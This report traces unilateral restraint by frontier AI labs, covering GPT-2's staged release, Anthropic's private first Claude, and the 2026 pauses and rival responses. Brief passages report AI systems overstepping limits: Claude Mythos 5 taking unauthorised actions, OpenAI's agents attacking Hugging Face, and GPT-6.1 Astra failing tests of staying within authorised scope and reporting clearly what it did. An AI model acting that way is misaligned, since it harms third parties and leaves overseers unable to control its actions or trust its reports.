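# When One AI Lab Holds Back: Unilateral Restraint and How Rivals Responded

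## What counts as a lab holding back on its own, and how can rivals respond?

Unilateral restraint in artificial intelligence is a company's decision not to do something it could have done, such as releasing a model or starting a training run, without an agreement that its rivals will do the same. The companies concerned are frontier labs, which build the most capable models at a given time. Since 2018, their restraint has ranged from one sentence in a founding document to a delay of at least six weeks in training a model. People inside and outside the industry disagree about whether any of it influenced a competitor.

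This report is mostly about five companies. OpenAI, which Sam Altman leads, released ChatGPT in November 2022. Anthropic, which Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, makes the Claude models and listed its shares on Nasdaq in November 2026. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs, is the AI lab of Google's parent company, Alphabet, and makes the Gemini models. Meta, which owns Facebook, published its Llama models with open weights, meaning that anyone could download, run and change the trained parameters. Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, is now called SpaceXAI.

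### Why slow down alone?

A company that stops alone may lose its lead and years of effort without making the world any safer, because its competitors keep going, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), a paper on who controls the pace of AI development. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) builds an economic model in which one lab's restraint achieves much less than a rule that binds every lab, and rivals may slow down or speed up in response.

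Still, a lab has reasons to hold back alone, including the danger of its own product. If a model escapes its developers' control or someone steals it, the lab that built it is harmed whatever its rivals were doing. In Gan's model, too, each lab bears part of the risk that its own speed adds, so it has some reason to slow down, though less than the industry as a whole would have.

A lab may also hold back in the hope of changing what competitors do. Anthropic calls this strategy the race to the top. A company adopts a safety practice, and competition for staff and customers then presses other companies to adopt it too. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, he asks that person to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few candidates have done so, he writes, the other companies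 become much more interested in the practice. He gives no count of such cases, and he is describing his own company's strategy. He also concedes that being ahead gives a lab more power to raise other companies' standards but also accelerates the field.

A lab may also have a less flattering, political motive for holding back. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, suggests that publicly putting safety ahead of growth may be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on someone else's terms. He also reports that David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, Sacks wrote, their talk was either an election-season trick or a bid for regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they regulate. A lab can have all of these motives at once, and outsiders have little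 way to tell how much each one matters. It is easier to establish what a lab gave up than why, so this section defines unilateral restraint as a lab giving something up without an agreement to do so.

### Three things that look similar

A delay counts as restraint if the company would have released the model had nobody raised a safety concern. Postponing a model because the company lacks the chips to serve it, or because the product is not yet worth selling, does not count, since the company had nothing ready to give up. Some cases involve mixed motives. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved the October release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said that the model had missed the company's thresholds for staying within its authorised scope and for reporting clearly to users what it had done. *国庆黄金周AI巨头动态* (2026), an article from the Chinese business and technology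 outlet Huxiu, adds that some investment-bank analysts thought the decision commercially smart, and that OpenAI soon released GPT-6.1 Sol, which came close to Astra on core agent tasks at a fifth of the price. On Jain's account, OpenAI would have released Astra without the safety concerns, so the case counts, though the company gave up less than the shelved release suggests.

A halt may also be ordered from outside, which is not restraint in the sense used here. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* reports that the US government ordered restrictions on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, within days of its public release. Halts after accidents are harder to classify. That summer, Anthropic paused training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents, in one of which its model Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Nolan (2026) notes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training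 following rogue agent hacks* that it was the second of the leading labs to reveal such a pause. A firm whose software has misbehaved would probably stop to fix it even if it had no competitors. The halt counts as restraint once it goes further than the repair requires, and only the company knows when that is. By contrast, Amodei said that no specific incident prompted the training delay he announced on 30 November 2026, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

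The last case that resembles a lab holding back on its own is the agreed pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), a paper on competition law, discusses a scheme by the researchers Alaga and Schuett that combines individual and collective pausing. Developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer stops training it, and other developers also pause while an investigation takes place. In the voluntary version, labs make no commitments and the scheme relies on public pressure. In another version, the labs sign a pausing agreement. US antitrust rules on conspiracy apply where at least two competitors have reached an agreement or a "meeting of the minds" that unreasonably restrains trade, so a lab that stops on its own raises little concern under those rules.

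Companies can agree on safety measures without agreeing to pause or slow down. On 29 September 2026 Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip company Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers safety controls and audits. As Gan points out, it sets no penalties and no limit on how fast anyone develops AI.

Calls for a slowdown also fall outside the definition. Curi, Mills and Fried (2026), in *OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race*, described a company that wanted others to slow the race, and Anthropic had asked in June for an "option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Neither company gave up a release or a training run by making its request. Embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a lab with access close to an employee's, are a borderline case. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic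 to admitting them whatever its rivals did, but left limits on speed to coordination among companies and governments. The commitment required Anthropic to give up some secrecy but not to slow down.

### Acts and promises

A lab that withholds a finished model or delays a training run gives something up immediately. Labs have also promised, or people have understood them to promise, to hold back in the future by staying behind the frontier, stepping aside for a safer competitor, or stopping if their safeguards fall short. Such promises usually have a trigger condition, the event that is supposed to put them into effect, and until it occurs the lab can carry on as before.

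The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University groups the ways of making an intention believable by when the sender bears the cost. Public commitments tie the sender's hands because breaking them in front of an audience is costly. Sunk costs are incurred at the start, while instalment costs fall due in the future. Reducible costs are also incurred at the start, but the sender can offset them over time. The labs' actions fit these categories fairly well. A delayed training run resembles a sunk cost because the lab can't recover the lost weeks. Withholding a model is closer to an instalment cost, since the lab forgoes more sales each month and can release the model at any time. If the work done during a delay later makes the model easier to sell, part of the cost was reducible.

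A promise to hold back if some condition is met works mainly by tying the lab's hands, so its wording matters a great deal. Amodei writes in his November essay that if Anthropic came to believe AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". That condition is a belief held by the people who would lose by acting on it, and outsiders cannot observe when they come to hold it. A published threshold on a named test would bind the lab more tightly.

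Private assurances bind a company least, because only the people who heard them can hold the company to them. If an executive tells an investor or a prospective employee that the company will not push the frontier, the people who were there may disagree years later about whether they heard a commitment, a description of current plans, or a hope. A rival that never heard the assurance cannot respond to it.

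### How rivals respond, and how gestures end

A rival's response to restraint can take five forms:

- Matching: the rival accepts a comparable cost of its own because the first lab did.
- Copying in form: the rival adopts the same kind of policy or document, without necessarily accepting the same cost.
- Endorsement: the rival praises the gesture and changes nothing. Musk's post "Dario is right", an hour after Amodei's September essay appeared, was an endorsement when he wrote it.
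- No response: the rival carries on with its existing plans.
- Exploitation: the rival uses the time or the market that the restrained lab gave up, for instance by courting customers who wanted the withheld product.

Carrying on as before can be hard to tell apart from exploiting a rival's restraint, because a competitor that keeps going gains ground on a lab that has stopped, even without deciding to. To count as exploitation, a response needs some sign that the competitor took advantage of the opening, such as an earlier release or a sales campaign aimed at the gap. One company can also respond in several ways at once, praising a pause in public while its sales staff take advantage of it.

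Matching is the strictest category, because the rival must give up something comparable and do so in response to the first lab's restraint. A rival that publishes a safety policy with looser conditions has copied only the form. If it later stops a training run under that policy, it has given something up, but this counts as matching only if the first lab's example was the reason.

Gestures also differ in outcome. A lab has kept a gesture if it did what it said for as long as it said, or if it is still honouring a commitment that remains in force. A gesture has expired if its term ran out or events left it without a purpose, as when other companies sell a model as capable as the one withheld. It has been narrowed if the commitment survives in name but covers fewer situations or demands less. A lab has dropped a gesture if it withdrew it or acted against it without saying so. Rewritten policies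 can make narrowing and dropping hard to tell apart, and the only way to distinguish them is to compare the old text with the new.

### Four questions for every case

How much a lab gives up by holding back depends on what it would otherwise have done, which usually only the lab knows. OpenAI states in *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September 2026 "at a real competitive cost", but it gives no figure. Amodei called Anthropic's six-week delay substantial because, he said, US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent that day, so investors did not obviously treat the delay as a loss, although one day's price also reflects other news. Outsiders can check release dates, prices and who has access to a model, but not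 an unpublished training schedule.

Rivals can see some forms of restraint more easily than others. They notice when a company announces a model and refuses to sell it, but they can't tell that a lab has held off on a training run unless the lab or an inspector reports it. In the same post, OpenAI complained of making safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Embedded evaluators are meant to reduce this uncertainty, and Amodei presents them in his September essay as the key step for verifying any commitment about the pace of development. Anthropic has since let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, examine internal data and interview staff about how fast its development is going.

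Dates alone cannot show whether a rival did something it would not otherwise have done. In an invented example, Labs A and B use computers of the same design. On 1 March a security researcher publishes a method for stealing model weights from such machines. Lab A announces on 5 March that it has halted training until it has fixed the flaw, and Lab B announces a halt on 12 March. B's engineers had ordered the halt on 2 March but needed ten days to bring a large run to a point where they could stop it without losing the work. B would have paused on the same day if A had kept training, even though the announcement dates suggest that B followed A.

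Better evidence would be a record of B's plans from before A's announcement, or some feature of B's pause that the security flaw does not explain, such as a promise to resume only when A does. A statement from B that it was following A would help, though companies also have reasons to claim solidarity. A rival may also slow down because of another lab's example and never announce it, in which case we could miss its response. Timing is ambiguous in real cases too. Landymore (2026) notes in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* that OpenAI's post of 30 November appeared hours after Anthropic announced its delay. The post may have been a reply, a text long in preparation, or both.

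The length of a lab's restraint should be judged against its lead over competitors. Holding back for six weeks means more when competitors are two months behind than when they are two years behind. If a lab promises to hold back when a certain event occurs, what matters is whether the promise lasts until that event, because only then does keeping it require a sacrifice.

### The cases in order of date

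- April 2018: OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building human-level AI first.
- February to November 2019: OpenAI publishes its language model GPT-2 in stages, from smaller to larger versions.
- 2022: Anthropic keeps its first Claude model private, a delay that Amodei later put at "roughly six months" in a talk at the Council on Foreign Relations.
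- Before March 2024: some outsiders come to believe, partly from private conversations, that Anthropic will not push the frontier.
- September 2023: Anthropic publishes its first responsible scaling policy, which ties further development and release to safeguards.
- 7 April 2026: Anthropic withholds Claude Mythos Preview from the public and gives selected partners access through Project Glasswing, according to University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap*.
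- April 2026: OpenAI restricts access to GPT-Rosalind, one of the models named in CSET's *‘Too Dangerous to Release’ Is Becoming AI’s New Normal* (2026).
- August 2026: OpenAI discloses a pause in part of its training after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face.
- About 1 September 2026: Anthropic discloses its own pause of several weeks, after incidents with its models.
- 12 September 2026: Anthropic commits itself to embedded evaluators, and the heads of rival labs endorse a slower pace.
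- September 2026: OpenAI pauses training and evaluation of its most capable models.
- Late September 2026: OpenAI shelves the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra.
- 30 November 2026: Anthropic announces that it is delaying its next model's pretraining, the first and usually most computation-heavy stage of training, from November to January.

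## What did OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 achieve?

GPT-2 was a language model that OpenAI trained to predict the next word in a text. Given the opening of a news story, it could write a continuation that stayed coherent for a page or more. It was a scaled-up version of OpenAI's earlier model GPT, with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), more than ten times as many as GPT had. It learned from 40 gigabytes of text on 8 million web pages. But OpenAI wrote in its announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (14 February 2019), that a good sample took a few tries and that even on familiar subjects only about half the samples were reasonable.

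With the post, OpenAI published a research paper, code for generating text and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model's trained weights, the training data and the training code. This was unusual because even large firms had for years treated open release of their best models as normal, according to Hyperdimensional's *Free as in Speech, or Free as in Beer?*, a newsletter essay on open-source AI.

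OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others, fill social media with faked or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing. People could already do all of this by hand, but OpenAI worried that the model would lower the cost and increase the scale. The company called its decision to withhold the full model an "experiment in responsible disclosure" and wrote that it was not sure the decision was right. It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, and hoped only to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time for discussion. Press coverage described GPT-2 as "too dangerous to release", a phrase that does not appear in OpenAI's post.

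OpenAI's restraint was unilateral, since no rival had agreed to do the same. OpenAI had no product to sell in 2019, so it lost only some goodwill among researchers. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark, who later left to co-found Anthropic, helped write the post.

### Nine months of stages

In February OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. In May it introduced the term "staged release", a move MIT Technology Review described as a revision of its stance. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's report on the episode, presented the whole nine months as one process. But the February post did not commit OpenAI to eventually publishing the full model, so the staging was at least partly improvised.

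| 2019 | Largest public version | What else OpenAI released |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | Research paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Sample outputs from all four sizes, part of the training data, a simple detector |
| August | 774 million | First edition of the report, a template contract for sharing models |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector, updated report |

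From May, OpenAI also shared the two larger versions with selected partners. Cornell University studied how readers respond to machine-written text, the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined extremist uses, and the universities of Oregon and Texas worked on bias and detection. The standard contract barred commercial use and required a progress update every four weeks. Partners had to submit manuscripts 30 days before publication, and OpenAI could refuse approval only on safety grounds. This kind of arrangement makes outside assessors depend on the company they assess. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford report, proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, so that auditors don't have to fear losing access after an unflattering result.

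Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain at Cornell gave GPT-2 the opening of a real New York Times article to continue, then asked people whether they found the result credible. When the researchers picked the most readable samples, readers found those from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 per cent of the time and those from the two larger versions around 75 per cent of the time, statistically similar to the figure for real articles. In a second study, without hand-picking, the three versions scored 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, from smallest to largest. Many participants noticed inaccuracies but explained them away because the story seemed plausible.

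In its November post, OpenAI treated the small gap between the last two scores as a reason to publish the full model. One weakness of this argument is that each version in a staged release is compared with the one already public, so a series of small steps can end in the release of a model that the developer would have refused to publish all at once.

Detectors improved, but not enough. OpenAI's first simple detector could tell the smallest version's output from human text 88 per cent of the time and the largest version's 74 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. By November a stronger detector caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output. OpenAI had estimated in August that a working system would probably need to be right 99.9 to 99.99 per cent of the time. Because people write most posts, even a small error rate would produce many false alarms. If a machine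 wrote one post in a hundred, a detector that was right 95 per cent of the time about both human and machine text would correctly flag 95 posts out of 10,000 and wrongly flag 495.

The Middlebury researchers showed that misuse was feasible. They trained GPT-2 further on white supremacist, jihadist, anarchist and Marxist-Leninist texts, and each model wrote propaganda roughly in the style of its ideology. OpenAI monitored public forums and found discussion of misuse and a few explicit plans, but no clear sharing of malicious code. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to press attention after the February announcement, and it had declined by mid-May. They could not see what governments or sophisticated criminals were doing. The monitoring also could not show whether abusers stayed away because OpenAI had withheld the best version or because the model was of little use to them.

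### Who held back and who built a copy

Some developers did follow OpenAI's example. Hugging Face, then a young company that made language software, released a chatbot demonstration based on GPT-2 in May 2019 but kept the large model back. AI21 Labs, a start-up, built a text generator called HAIM and published only a version with 345 million parameters, which it described as equal in size to the public versions of GPT-2 and another model, Grover. AI21 based its limit on what others had published, so it appears to have been matching their restraint. However, the account of both companies comes mostly from OpenAI, which wanted to show that its experiment was working.

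The best-documented case is Grover, a model that could both generate and detect fake news, built by a team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. The team published the smaller versions and gave the largest, Grover-Mega, to more than 30 research groups that applied for it. Rowan Zellers, who led the work, wrote in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover* (2019) that OpenAI's staged release had partly inspired his team's decision to share Grover-Mega with researchers. Developers who follow another lab's example rarely say so, but his account is ambiguous. He also complained that OpenAI had let journalists try its best model while offering researchers a "watered-down" one. His team may have been copying OpenAI's caution, trying to give researchers better access than OpenAI had, or both.

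On 17 September 2019 the Grover team let anyone download Grover-Mega. The notice mentioned that NeurIPS had accepted the team's paper but gave no further reason. Zellers had already argued that current generators were too clumsy to do much damage, and that a serious adversary would build something bigger, since training the largest Grover cost only $35,000. He also argued that defenders needed the strongest generator available because it was the best detector. Checking every applicant took a lot of time, he added, and his team had invented the rules on its own. The Grover team had followed OpenAI in holding back its model, but it made Grover-Mega public seven weeks before OpenAI released the full GPT-2.

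By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five other groups that had rebuilt GPT-2, and none had yet published a full-size model. Connor Leahy, a student at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he would publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. His copy turned out to be much worse than the original, so he gave up little by holding it back. Still, in *Addendum*, his evaluation of the model, he worried that someone could use it as a shortcut to a better one, and wrote that releasing it would undermine his message. In 2020 he helped found EleutherAI, which built and published open models in the style of GPT-3.

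Two master's students at Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, published their own version of GPT-2 in August. In *OpenGPT-2*, they and their colleagues put the cost of training at about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google provided through a research programme. Neither student had worked on language models before. They took the published code for Grover and changed its training objective to GPT-2's. They followed the data collection method in OpenAI's paper, gathering web pages that Reddit users had linked to and voted up, then removing Wikipedia, near-duplicates and very short texts. On most tests their model predicted text about as well as the original. They published it because others could also replicate GPT-2 and because, like Zellers, they thought large models were the best defence against machine-written text.

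The Brown team got its code from one cautious project and its recipe from another. It also tried several times to contact GPT-2's developers, without success. Solaiman and colleagues complained that OpenAI had been largely unable to find out how far the replication efforts had got. Both sides wanted to coordinate, or at least to talk, but they mostly failed.

Large companies mostly continued to develop and publish language models. In June DeepMind discussed GPT-2 and the importance of publication norms, an endorsement that required no sacrifice. NVIDIA trained a GPT-2-style model with 8.3 billion parameters that summer. In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model slightly bigger than GPT-2, with an analysis of its effects on society. In October Google published T5, a family of models with up to 11 billion parameters, although T5 converts one text into another and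 is less suited to open-ended writing. In November OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but said it had kept to its plan so that the field would have a test case of a complete staged release. OpenAI's restraint had largely lost its effect by the time the full model came out on 5 November, the date given in The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

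The staged release delayed the publication of any model comparable in size to the full GPT-2 by about six months. Three other groups showed some willingness to hold back too, as did a student who had made an inferior copy of GPT-2. None of them was a large company with a budget comparable to OpenAI's.

### A stunt, a blow to science or a rehearsal?

Many specialists in language processing thought that OpenAI had withheld the model to get attention. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) reported this view a day after the announcement, though Howard did not share it. No public evidence settles what OpenAI's motive was. Showing the best model to journalists is consistent with seeking publicity, but the nine months of contracts, forum monitoring and detector research are harder to explain that way, since the headlines had come in the first week. OpenAI could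 also have wanted both publicity and to limit misuse. If Solaiman and colleagues are right, the publicity itself prompted the talk of misuse.

Howard, who co-founded the research group fast.ai, focused more on whom the staged release would stop. He estimated from the model's size that training it would take about 80 graphics processors for a month, costing roughly $50,000 at rental prices of the time, or perhaps twice that with trial and error. He expected at least a couple of months to pass before the first replication, and he welcomed the delay. But a foreign government planning a disinformation campaign could easily find $100,000, while small organisations that might defend against one could not. He reached no firm conclusion. The Brown students' bill later matched his lower estimate, and OpenAI's own report conceded that staging mainly affects abusers with low or middling resources.

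Other critics feared for open science. Hugh Zhang, an editor at the online magazine The Gradient, argued in its *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* (2019) that hiding technologies of deception is the wrong defence, because they lose their power once the public knows about them, as happened with Photoshop. He also feared that other researchers would copy OpenAI and end the culture of sharing. The digital-rights group EFF objected that a unilateral decision by a respected lab endangered the norm of open publication. VentureBeat pointed out that outsiders could not fully verify the results.

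GPT-2 was fully available within nine months, so the direct damage to research was limited. There was still some damage, since OpenAI's timeline lists only a portion of the training data among its releases, and the Brown team could not tell whether its filtering matched the original. Zhang's fear about the wider culture did not come true in 2019, when Salesforce and Google were still publishing large models, but it looks much more accurate for the years after 2020. He had also suggested that OpenAI compromise by committing to release the model by a specific date. OpenAI did roughly that in August, when it spoke of releasing the full version in "a few months", though it said that misuse or a partner's findings could change the plan.

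Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, defended the company in The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* (2019). He doubted that the model would stay secret and expected a copy online within a few months, which was about right. He thought the decision was valuable as practice, because the field could debate publication over a model with limited consequences and work out expectations before a dangerous one arrived. He also hoped that the delay would give lawmakers time to respond.

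The staged release produced some lasting habits, such as giving outside researchers early access under contract and monitoring for misuse between stages. Irene Solaiman, the first author of OpenAI's report, still described staged release as a recommended tactic in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). But GPT-2's release did not produce a rule for sharing models. Solaiman and colleagues concluded in 2019 that no standard was possible yet, and that developers urgently needed a principled way to weigh benefits against risks. Without one, the next lab would have to make up its own policy, as the Grover team had done.

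OpenAI misjudged the timing of the harm it forecast. In *GPT-2 five years later*, the software developer Simon Willison (2024) quotes a retrospective by Jack Clark, who by then worked at Anthropic. Clark still thought that forecasts based on a good understanding of a technology eventually come true. But he thought people like him had a poor record of predicting when, at what scale and how severely, which he called a big problem when such forecasts are used to justify policy in the present. By May 2024, Willison noted, anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for $20. That figure does not apply to the 1.5-billion-parameter version, but larger open models had long since made that version obsolete.

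### From waiting lists back to open weights

With GPT-3, in June 2020, OpenAI kept the weights and began to sell access instead of releasing them in stages. Customers sent text to OpenAI's servers through a programming interface and got text back. OpenAI said at the time that the income would pay for research, that smaller firms could not run so large a model themselves, and that it could cut off anyone who abused the model. Restricting access, which had lost OpenAI goodwill in 2019, now brought in revenue. OpenAI also needed the money. Contrary Research's *The Openness of AI*, an investor's history of the question, connects OpenAI's growing need for computing power with the billions it raised from Microsoft. Because the policy now served both safety and business, it is impossible to tell from the policy alone which mattered more.

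DALL-E 2, an image generator that OpenAI announced in April 2022, offers a better test because a rival released a similar model openly within months. OpenAI admitted users gradually from a waiting list. An unrelated open-source model called DALL-E mini soon became more popular, according to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter on AI. On 22 August, Stability AI published the weights of Stable Diffusion, a generator of similar quality. Stability had also planned a staged release, starting with a version on its own servers, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after that version appeared. OpenAI dropped its waiting list on 28 September, five weeks after Stable Diffusion's open release.

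The timing suggests that competition forced OpenAI to end the waitlist, but does not prove it. OpenAI credited better safety systems, which it said it had developed by watching how people used the system. In July, a month before Stable Diffusion's open release, OpenAI had already begun inviting a million people from the waitlist and charging for extra images. The waitlist was already going to shrink, so Stable Diffusion can at most have hastened its end. But Stable Diffusion did remove much of the reason for holding back, since anyone determined to make harmful images could now do so on a home computer.

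That week, on 1 October 2022, Altman emailed OpenAI's board that he wanted to publish a language model about as capable as GPT-3, and small enough to run on consumer hardware, before "Stability or someone else" did. The email became public in the lawsuit *Musk v. Altman*, and Willison (2026) reproduces the passage. Altman thought the release would discourage others from publishing similarly powerful models and make it harder for new projects to find funding. One could defend the first aim on safety grounds, as a way to keep stronger models from spreading, but the second is about competition. In 2019 OpenAI had held back weights in the hope of influencing what others published, and now its chief executive was proposing to give weights away for the same purpose. OpenAI did not carry out the plan at the time, so this single email is evidence only of how Altman reasoned.

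OpenAI did not publish the weights of a new language model until August 2025, when it released two under the name gpt-oss but kept its most capable models closed. Asked about open weights on 31 January of that year, Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" (Willison, 2025). He added that not all his colleagues agreed and that it was not the highest priority. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published the weights of a strong reasoning model less than two weeks earlier.

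Some evidence suggests that secrecy spread between labs as a safety norm. In May 2022 Google declined to publish its image generator Imagen, citing the risk of misuse. Meta published OPT, a family of language models up to the size of GPT-3, but gave the largest version only to researchers who applied, much as the Grover team had done. Both choices were consistent with concerns raised in the debate over GPT-2, though neither company named that debate as the reason.

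OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights even after Meta and others published better models from 2023 on. If misuse had been the main reason to keep the weights private, that reason would have weakened once better models were available, as OpenAI accepted for GPT-2 in 2019. GPT-2's staged release gave labs a respectable argument for keeping weights private and methods for doing so, but commercial interest better explains why they continued.

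## What happened after Anthropic kept its first chatbot private in 2022?

OpenAI announced GPT-2 and its decision to withhold the full model on the same day. Three years later, Anthropic had a working chatbot but did not tell the public that the model existed or that the company was holding it back. Anthropic's earliest known statement on the subject dates from 8 March 2023, more than three months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

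Anthropic described its decision to keep Claude private in two sentences of a long essay, *Core views on AI safety* (2023). It wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research instead of deploying it publicly. It had since begun to deploy the model because the gap between Claude and the best publicly available systems had narrowed. Most other information comes from interviews that executives gave years later and from journalists' anonymous sources.

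### Six months or a year?

Anthropic's co-founders have given slightly different dates. Tom Brown, who runs the company's computing infrastructure, recalled in a 2025 podcast interview that a version of Claude was running in the messaging service Slack perhaps nine months before ChatGPT. That would be about March 2022, though later in the conversation, transcribed in InfoCaptor's *Anthropic Co-founder*, he placed the same period in the summer. Ben Mann, another co-founder, has also described a friends-and-family version in Slack in March 2022. According to a press account, Anthropic finished the model at the end of August, about three months before ChatGPT. Amodei's figure of roughly six months, which he gave in early 2025 at the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, does not establish when the delay began.

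These accounts may describe different versions of the model. Anthropic could have shown friends an early chatbot in March, kept training it, and considered a much better version finished in August. It opened Claude to business customers on 14 March 2023, a year after the first Slack bot and six and a half months after the end of August. Amodei's figure fits if he was counting from the finished model, but is too low if he was counting from the first usable one.

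ChatGPT started a race when it was released on 30 November 2022, so only the part of either period before that date can have been an attempt to avoid starting one. By then Anthropic had held back for between three and nine months. Amodei has since said that the company felt free to release Claude once a competitor had moved first, but the release took another three and a half months. That delay looks more like ordinary product preparation than restraint.

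### Reasons given then and later

Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that Anthropic held the chatbot back for two reasons. The technology was so new that the company was unsure of its safety properties, and it was also unsure whether it wanted to be the one to "kick off a race". He put more weight on the second reason in a later conversation with the Indian podcaster Nikhil Kamath, which NDTV reported. He said Anthropic had feared an arms race that would leave it too little time to build such systems safely.

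Anthropic did not mention a race when it explained in a March 2023 essay why it had kept Claude private, but elsewhere in the essay it warned that rapid progress could set off competitive races in which companies deploy untrustworthy systems. It also wrote that it generally did not publish research on making models more capable, to avoid speeding up progress, and that it tried to be careful about demonstrating frontier capabilities. Amodei's later explanation fits these passages well, so he probably did not invent it afterwards. But no public record from 2022 shows how much the fear of a race influenced the decision.

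Amodei describes a company that saw the danger and chose to wait, but Brown remembers Anthropic as still undecided when OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Brown said that Anthropic did not know whether it wanted to launch the chatbot as a product or whether doing so would be good for the world, and that it had not thought through how it would have a good effect. Both men could be right about their own thinking, since co-founders can have different reasons for the same delay.

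When Anthropic explained why it was finally deploying Claude, it wrote that the gap to the public state of the art was "smaller". Some readers took this to mean that Claude was still ahead. That reading fit poorly with what people outside the company had heard about Anthropic's intention to stay just behind the frontier.

### What did the delay cost?

Amodei told Kamath that the decision was "very commercially expensive" and that Anthropic had probably given up the lead in consumer AI because of it. The consumer market was certainly large. ChatGPT had more than 30 million users two months after launch, according to a New York Times report of February 2023, and Willison thought that figure much more reliable than the 100 million then circulating. It is less clear that Anthropic could have won those users.

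Brown doubts that Anthropic could have launched the chatbot at all. He later said that the company lacked the serving infrastructure, the computers and software that let a model answer many people at once. Anthropic had started with seven co-founders, and about 25 people from OpenAI joined within a few months. Brown spent the company's first year building the systems and obtaining the computing power to train a model, which is a separate job from serving a mass product. Anthropic did not open a public chat website until July 2023.

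After two years of selling access to its models, OpenAI was much better prepared, but it still struggled. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded in September 2026, Brockman recalled that every system that could break did after the launch. The login system became a major bottleneck, and engineers had to rush more efficient code for running the model from research into the public service. Anthropic might have coped by admitting people slowly from a waiting list, but it would have missed the sudden mass adoption that made ChatGPT so valuable.

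However, Anthropic's lack of servers resulted partly from its caution. Brown said the company hesitated too long to build the infrastructure because it was unsure about launching, and he counts this as a lesson. Had Anthropic decided in March 2022 to sell a chatbot, it would have had eight months to prepare before ChatGPT appeared. It therefore gave up a chance to build a consumer product during 2022, which is a smaller loss than giving up a product that was ready to ship. Amodei's claim that Anthropic "probably" lost the consumer lead could be right, but it depends on a launch that nobody at the company had prepared.

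It was also hard to foresee how much Anthropic would give up by holding its chatbot back. About 200 people tested ChatGPT before its release, and Brockman said OpenAI had to pay them to use it. He had not expected people to love a product based on GPT-3.5, a weaker model than GPT-4, which OpenAI already had. Brown likewise said Anthropic had not known a chatbot would be such a big deal. If Anthropic's leaders thought in 2022 that they were passing up a modest product, their decision is weaker evidence of how much they would sacrifice for safety than if they had expected ChatGPT's success.

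Losing the consumer market did no lasting harm to Anthropic's standing. Brown said it was unclear that the company would succeed until Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model released in 2024, became popular with programmers. According to *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story in Daily Sabah, Anthropic spent about three years catching up with OpenAI, and the positions reversed in late 2025 after Anthropic updated its programming tool, Claude Code. In his Stratechery interview, Brockman partly agreed that OpenAI had been late to agents, which carry out tasks instead of just answering questions. He also defended ChatGPT's billion users as an investment that would bring returns later.

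Amodei has a reason to put the cost of the delay high, because a higher cost makes the story a better answer to people who think Anthropic's talk of its mission is marketing. He told it at the Council on Foreign Relations after his host, Michael Froman, asked for examples that would answer such a cynic.

### OpenAI's two weeks in November

OpenAI had its own chatbot projects well before ChatGPT. Some employees were working on what they called a "super-assistant", and co-founder John Schulman was separately working on a chat interface. GPT-4 finished training in about August 2022. Four people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI officials had considered launching a chat-based assistant alongside GPT-4 in March 2023.

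In mid-November, Altman heard rumours of Anthropic's chatbot. According to the same four people, he told employees to get a chatbot ready as quickly as possible. One of them recalled the feeling that "we got to ship this in two weeks". OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November.

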